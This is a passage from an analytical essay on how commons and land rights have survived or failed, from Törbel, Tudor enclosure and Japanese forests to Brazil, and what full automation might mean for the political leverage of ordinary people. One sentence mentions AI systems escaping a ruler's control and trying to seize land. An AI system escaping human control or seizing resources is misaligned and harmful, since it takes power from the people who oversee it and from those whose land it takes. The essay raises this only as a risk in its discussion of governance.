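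The proposal also has no rule for paying out the money. Irwin and colleagues want governments to introduce the tax soon, because they share Kulveit and colleagues' worry that a state living on AI revenue may lose interest in its citizens. They compare such a state to oil states, and wrongly say that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments have spent a large part of their oil income on public jobs and services. A better lesson from these countries is that a state can share its income generously while giving people little say over how much they get.

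### A plot or a payment

Suppose a plot that feeds one person initially rents for £2,000 a year, the price of the food it grows. One person has a reserved right to farm such a plot. Another gets a payment that starts at £4,000 a year, enough to buy twice as much food. The payment grows by 3 per cent a year, while land rents and food prices grow by 8 per cent.

After fifteen years, the payment no longer buys a full year's food. After thirty, it has grown to about £9,700, but a year's food costs about £20,100. The payment then buys less than half of what its recipient needs, while the person with the plot has eaten the same amount throughout.

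A reserved quantity can also fail, because it does not grow when a family has more children and is worth little if the resource disappears. In 1980 the US Congress gave rural Alaskans first claim to fish and game on federal land when there is not enough for everyone. The Yukon River's Chinook salmon later collapsed, and in 2024 Alaska and Canada agreed to stop fishing for them for seven years. First claim was of little use with so few salmon, whereas a family could still spend its dividend on other food.

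Sharing the rental income also helps people who never had a commons. Suppose a district has 1,000 plots and 4,000 people. Reserving the plots for the families who farm them feeds 1,000 people but does nothing for the other 3,000, who may include tenants, nurses and people whose grandparents lost their land. If companies rent all the plots for £20,000 each and everyone shares the income equally, each person gets £5,000. As long as food costs £2,000 per person, everyone can eat and has £3,000 left for medicine, school fees or a move to the city. Most people would probably prefer this, and the land also produces more.

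But if companies rented farmland everywhere and a year's food rose to £20,000, as in the earlier example, £5,000 would buy only three months' worth. Payments are therefore safer when other districts keep farming.

Some tribes combine the two by leasing out part of their reserved water, usually with permission from Congress. When a lease ends, the tribe can take the water back, which someone who receives only a dividend cannot do.

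## Why protections held or failed

A tribe can take back leased water only if somebody will make the tenant stop using it. Titles, vetoes and reserved shares also depend on enforcement. In the commons that have lasted longest, users have done much of the enforcement themselves.

### Törbel and the eight principles

The villagers of Törbel, in the Swiss Alps, wrote down rules for their common pastures and woods in 1483. Outsiders could not send animals to the summer pasture, and buying land in the village gave them no right to the commons. Under a rule of 1517, no household could send up more cows than it could feed over the winter. Everyone with grazing rights had to do some upkeep work each year. A local official fined people who exceeded their limit and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to enforce the rule. The anthropologist Robert Netting, who did fieldwork there in the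 1970s, found the system still running and the pasture in good condition.

Törbel was one of the cases from which Ostrom drew the eight design principles in *Governing the Commons* (1990). *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested the principles against 91 later studies. It took 77 cases from the most detailed studies and recorded which principles were present in each, and whether the users had managed the resource well over the long term. It also split three of the principles in two. The totals below vary because few studies covered every principle.

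| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1b. It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2a. The rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2b. What users get matches what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can help to change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
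| 4a. Somebody monitors the users and the resource | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4b. The monitors are users, or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Penalties start small and rise with the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Governments don't challenge users' right to make rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Small groups belong to larger ones, in several layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

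Each principle was associated with success more often than not. The figures probably overstate the principles' effect slightly, because a researcher who has seen a commons thrive may be more likely to describe its rules as clear. A village may also find it easier to pay for patrols if its forest is already in good condition.

Most of the principles are about how members stop one another from taking too much. Clear boundaries also help against neighbours and strangers of roughly equal strength. Only the last two concern governments and other larger bodies, and they have the weakest statistical links with success. Outside recognition could still be important, because success here meant looking after the resource, and a village that had already lost its pasture to a mining lease would probably not be among the cases.

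### When the taker is a government

The Swiss state has posed little threat to commoners, and *Commons and peasant studies*, by Haller, Liechti and Mann, describes their tenure as politically secured. In Japan, most upland forest and meadow was the shared property of villages by about 1600, and each village decided when households could cut firewood or grass and how much. But the Meiji government, which came to power in 1868, wanted to nationalise forests and end these common rights.

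*Defining and Dividing Property Rights in the Commons* (McKean, 1991) credits legal protection with helping Japan's commons system survive. The country's civil code still leaves common rights to local custom. But commons shrank from about half of Japan's forests and grasslands before the Meiji period to about a tenth by 2013, according to The Japan Times' *Fuji meet wrestles with issues common to commons worldwide* (2013). For forests alone, the 1990 forest census puts the share at 4.56 per cent, divided among 59,209 groups, two-thirds of which held no more than 5 hectares each.

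*External impacts on traditional commons and present-day changes* (Shimada, 2014) describes how eleven villages near Kyoto changed their membership rules to deal with newcomers who commuted to the city, but found no way to cope with cheap imported timber. Villages across Japan had planted cedar and cypress on their commons, expecting to sell the trees at a good price. When the price fell, people stopped tending the plantations, and disease spread. The villagers kept their rights to the forest but lost their reason to look after it. An automated sector that sold very cheap timber or food could weaken a commons in the same way without taking any of it.

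The membership rules also affect people who lose their land elsewhere. A national survey in 2000 found that almost half of Japan's larger forest commons gave newcomers no rights, and another third set conditions.

Good management can make a resource more attractive to seize. In the enclosure model, if enclosers paid no compensation, a well-run commons was more profitable to seize than a badly run one. Forest carbon may be a real example. Forests tend to store more carbon where local people have more say over the rules, and since the late 2000s international schemes have offered money for keeping that carbon in place. Sandbrook, Nelson and colleagues warned in *Carbon, forests and the REDD paradox* (2010) that the money would tempt central governments to take back forests they had handed over to villages. Phelps, Webb and Agrawal raised the same worry in *Does REDD+ threaten to recentralize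 forest governance?* (2010).

Both were forecasts, and at least one project had the opposite result. On the Tanzanian island of Pemba, a carbon scheme that began in 2010 gave communities in 18 wards legal rights over their forests. Sandbrook and colleagues thought governments were most likely to hand over control to communities where the rule of law was fairly strong and the forest was not worth much. An automated sector would raise the value of the resources it wanted, which by their reasoning would make governments less likely to give communities control of them.

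### Tudor laws against enclosure

A village that cannot stop a stronger party from taking its resources on its own needs leverage over that party, or over someone even stronger. The Black Death gave villagers in medieval England leverage over their lords, because it killed so many people that lords competed for tenants. Over the next century and a half, rents fell and serfdom mostly disappeared.

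By the early sixteenth century the population was growing again, and many enclosers wanted the land for sheep. Thomas More complained in *Utopia* (1516) that one shepherd could look after land that had needed many hands when it grew crops. Because these enclosers needed so few workers, villagers could not put pressure on them by threatening to withhold their work. In this respect, the sheep farms resembled an automated mine more than the enclosed arable farms of the eighteenth century did.

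The Crown still wanted people as soldiers and taxpayers. In 1489 Parliament passed an act against letting farmhouses fall into ruin, citing the weakening of the country's defences as one reason. Anyone who let a house with 20 acres or more of ploughland decay could lose half the profits of the land until he rebuilt the house. But the money went to the owner's immediate lord, who had to claim it, and lords were often enclosing land themselves. In 1536 Parliament let the Crown act in some counties if the lord did nothing.

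Cardinal Wolsey, Henry VIII's chief minister, made the most serious attempt to enforce the laws against enclosure. He sent out commissioners in 1517 and took more than 200 landowners to court. But in 1523 he needed Parliament to grant new taxes, so he suspended action against enclosers. Landowners had leverage over the Crown because they held most of the money it needed.

In 1548 Protector Somerset, who governed for the young Edward VI, sent out commissioners again. The local magistrates were landowners, and John Hales, the best known of the commissioners, complained that landowners packed the juries with their own servants and that tenants feared eviction if they gave evidence.

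### Kett's rebellion

Many villagers took the new commissioners as a sign that the government was on their side. In July 1549, people near Wymondham in Norfolk began pulling down fences, including some that belonged to Robert Kett, a tanner and landowner. Kett agreed with them and became their leader. About 16,000 people camped on a heath outside Norwich, and many of the city's poor supported them. The rebels sent the king 29 demands, one of which would have stopped lords from grazing their own animals on the commons.

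The rebels captured Norwich and drove out the first army sent against them. The government sent a larger one under the Earl of Warwick, with more than a thousand German mercenaries. Warwick's army defeated the rebels on 27 August, killing perhaps 3,000 of them, and the government hanged Kett in December. English soldiers might have hesitated to kill villagers who wanted their grazing back, but the mercenaries had no families in Norfolk and did not need its commons.

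Somerset lost power that autumn, partly because other nobles blamed him for encouraging the revolts. The next Parliament confirmed that lords could enclose waste land if they left enough for their tenants. Parliament also made it a capital crime for a dozen or more people to keep pulling down fences after being ordered to disperse.

Fear of revolt sometimes achieved more than revolt did. In 1596, after several bad harvests, a handful of men in Oxfordshire tried to start a rising against enclosers, but hardly anyone joined. The government executed two of them but also prosecuted local enclosers, and Parliament soon passed new laws to protect ploughland, though the grain shortage would have given it a reason to do so anyway. In 1624 Parliament repealed most of the laws against turning ploughland into pasture.

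Commoners at Epping Forest and the Dongria Kondh at Niyamgiri did much better, although nobody on the other side needed their labour. At Epping, a rich city paid for the lawsuit. At Niyamgiri, villagers had India's Forest Rights Act, campaigners across India and abroad, and a court that the government obeyed. The Act itself resulted from a campaign by tribal groups and their allies. Sandbrook and colleagues trace the recognition of Indigenous land in Brazil to similar social movements in the 1970s and 1980s. These cases suggest that people can protect their land without economic leverage of their own, if they have allies and the state follows its own laws.

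### Does a state need its people?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states follow such laws, and listen to voters, largely because they depend on their people. States have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave rulers reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives.

AI could remove each of these reasons. If AI systems did most of the work, taxes on them could replace taxes on wages. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders, so a government would always have a force like Warwick's mercenaries. With good enough surveillance, it might also stop protests before they began. Elections could continue, but the government could ignore the results with much less risk.

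On this view, taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income would not restore people's influence. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them reasonably willing to pay, but if citizens depend on the government's payments instead, it can threaten to stop them.

The usual comparison is with oil states. A government that lives on oil revenue can keep taxes low and buy the loyalty of the army and important families, so it has less need to bargain with everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues take this as evidence that states become more independent of their citizens when they need those citizens less.

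Political scientists disagree about how strong that evidence is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past and found in 2011 that oil had not made them more authoritarian in the long run. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took control of the revenue from foreign companies. Norway has plenty of oil and remains highly democratic, although UCLA Luskin's *Can Norway Keep Its Democratic Edge Amid Rising Inequality?* reports falling trust in its institutions. But it was a democracy with strong courts and parties decades before it found oil, so its example is encouraging mainly for countries that already have such institutions when AI revenue arrives.

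The comparison with oil states may also understate the problem, because no government has yet been able to do without people altogether. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, and somebody still needs the work that most of their citizens do.

Being needed does not by itself protect people. Migrants do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates but have almost no political rights, because employers can replace workers who complain and the state can deport them. Slave-owners in the American South also depended on the labour of the people they enslaved. Labour gives people leverage only if they can withhold it, which usually requires some legal freedom.

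The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with most of this argument in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, but doubts that taxes matter much. He thinks ordinary people have influence because the system needs them to work and because they could rebel. Tudor England fits this fairly well, since the Crown's need for taxes helped the landowners, while the fear of revolt occasionally helped the villagers. If he is right, continuing to tax ordinary people's incomes would do little to preserve their influence.

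*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will eventually make authoritarian governments less secure, because they would have many redundant and angry citizens and would depend on AI systems that they could neither fully control nor punish. The threat of prison, which can deter a general from disloyalty, would not work on a machine. This gives dictators a reason to hesitate before replacing their armies. It is less reassuring for outsiders, who would gain nothing if the AI systems that escaped the ruler's control also tried to take their land.

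### Voters who don't work

Governments can listen to people whose work they don't need, and pensioners are a good example. Most have no job, yet politicians in rich democracies are afraid of upsetting them. Nearly 22 per cent of people in the European Union are 65 or over, and older citizens are more likely to vote, as Vlandas points out in *Grey power, pension reforms and the politics of slow growth in Europe*.

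British governments have learned this twice. In 2017 Theresa May proposed making more old people pay for their care from the value of their homes, and The Political Quarterly counts this among the reasons she lost her majority. In 2024 a new Labour government with a huge majority stopped paying most pensioners a winter fuel allowance of £200 or £300. The CSPA, which lobbies for retired civil servants, says the cut contributed to Labour's fall in the polls. It has an interest in saying so, but the government did restore the payment to about three-quarters of pensioners in 2025.

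Herders and forest villagers lack several of the pensioners' advantages. Pensioners are a large share of the electorate, and they have working children who don't want to see them go cold. Most younger voters also expect to be pensioners one day, while hardly any voters expect to become herders.

If machines did nearly all the work, most voters would be in the pensioners' position, and a majority that still controlled the government could vote itself an income. But outsiders might lose as a result. Suppose 5,000 of a country's fifty million people are herders, and a mine on their land would pay every citizen £20 a year. Voters might well give up the money to protect the herders. Far fewer would do so if they had no wages and the mine would pay them £5,000 a year each, so the herders could lose their pasture even if elections survived full automation.

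Small groups can still keep a good deal of land. Indigenous people are less than 1 per cent of Brazil's population, but their territories cover about 13 per cent of the country. Ranchers and miners would like to use much of that land, and constitutional rights, courts and sympathetic voters have done the most to protect it. That protection is always open to attack. In September 2023 Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that Indigenous people could claim land even if they had not been occupying it in 1988, but by the end of the year Congress had passed a law that barred such claims.

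Habits of obeying courts and holding elections may outlast the conditions that produced them. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* describes research on the "protective belt" that civil society and the rule of law form around a democracy, and raises the question of whether that belt would hold if computers did most production. Past experience can't settle this, because pensioners and Indigenous Brazilians, who have had little economic leverage, have lived among a majority who had some.

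### Maps, patrols and lawsuits

AI could also make it easier for commons users to defend themselves. Monitoring was among the principles most strongly linked with success in the test of Ostrom's principles, but patrolling a large forest on foot takes a lot of time. In a trial in the Peruvian Amazon, published in 2021, researchers gave about half of 76 Indigenous communities satellite alerts of new clearings, along with training and pay for people to check them. This reduced forest loss in those communities by about half in the first year, but only by about a fifth in the second.

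The alerts showed villagers where to look, but the villagers still had to go there and confront whoever was cutting the trees, or persuade the authorities to do it. The trial also tested the system mainly against small-scale and illegal clearing. A company with a government licence would not need to avoid detection. Detailed maps can even help such a company by showing which land has no registered owner.

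AI might help people who want to change the law. Some places, including Switzerland and about half of American states, let citizens put proposals to a public vote. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI will make such campaigns cheaper by drafting laws and finding supporters. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* predicts that AI assistants will shift some power from lawmakers to the people they represent. A few thousand herders could then run a national campaign they could not have afforded before. But a mining company could use the same tools to campaign against them, and *The AI Democracy Dilemma* also warns that fake content and weaker civil society could leave voters less able to judge between the two campaigns.

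Cheap AI might make the most difference in lawsuits, because few villages have a wealthy backer like the City of London to pay for them. Suppose a case today costs a village £50,000, which it doesn't have, and a mining company £500,000. If AI cut both bills by 99 per cent, the village could bring the case for £500. The company would pay £5,000 and could spend the £495,000 it saved on appeals and countersuits, which the village would have to answer. Courts would therefore need to limit how much either side could file, or the village might start its case and then run out of money before the judgment.
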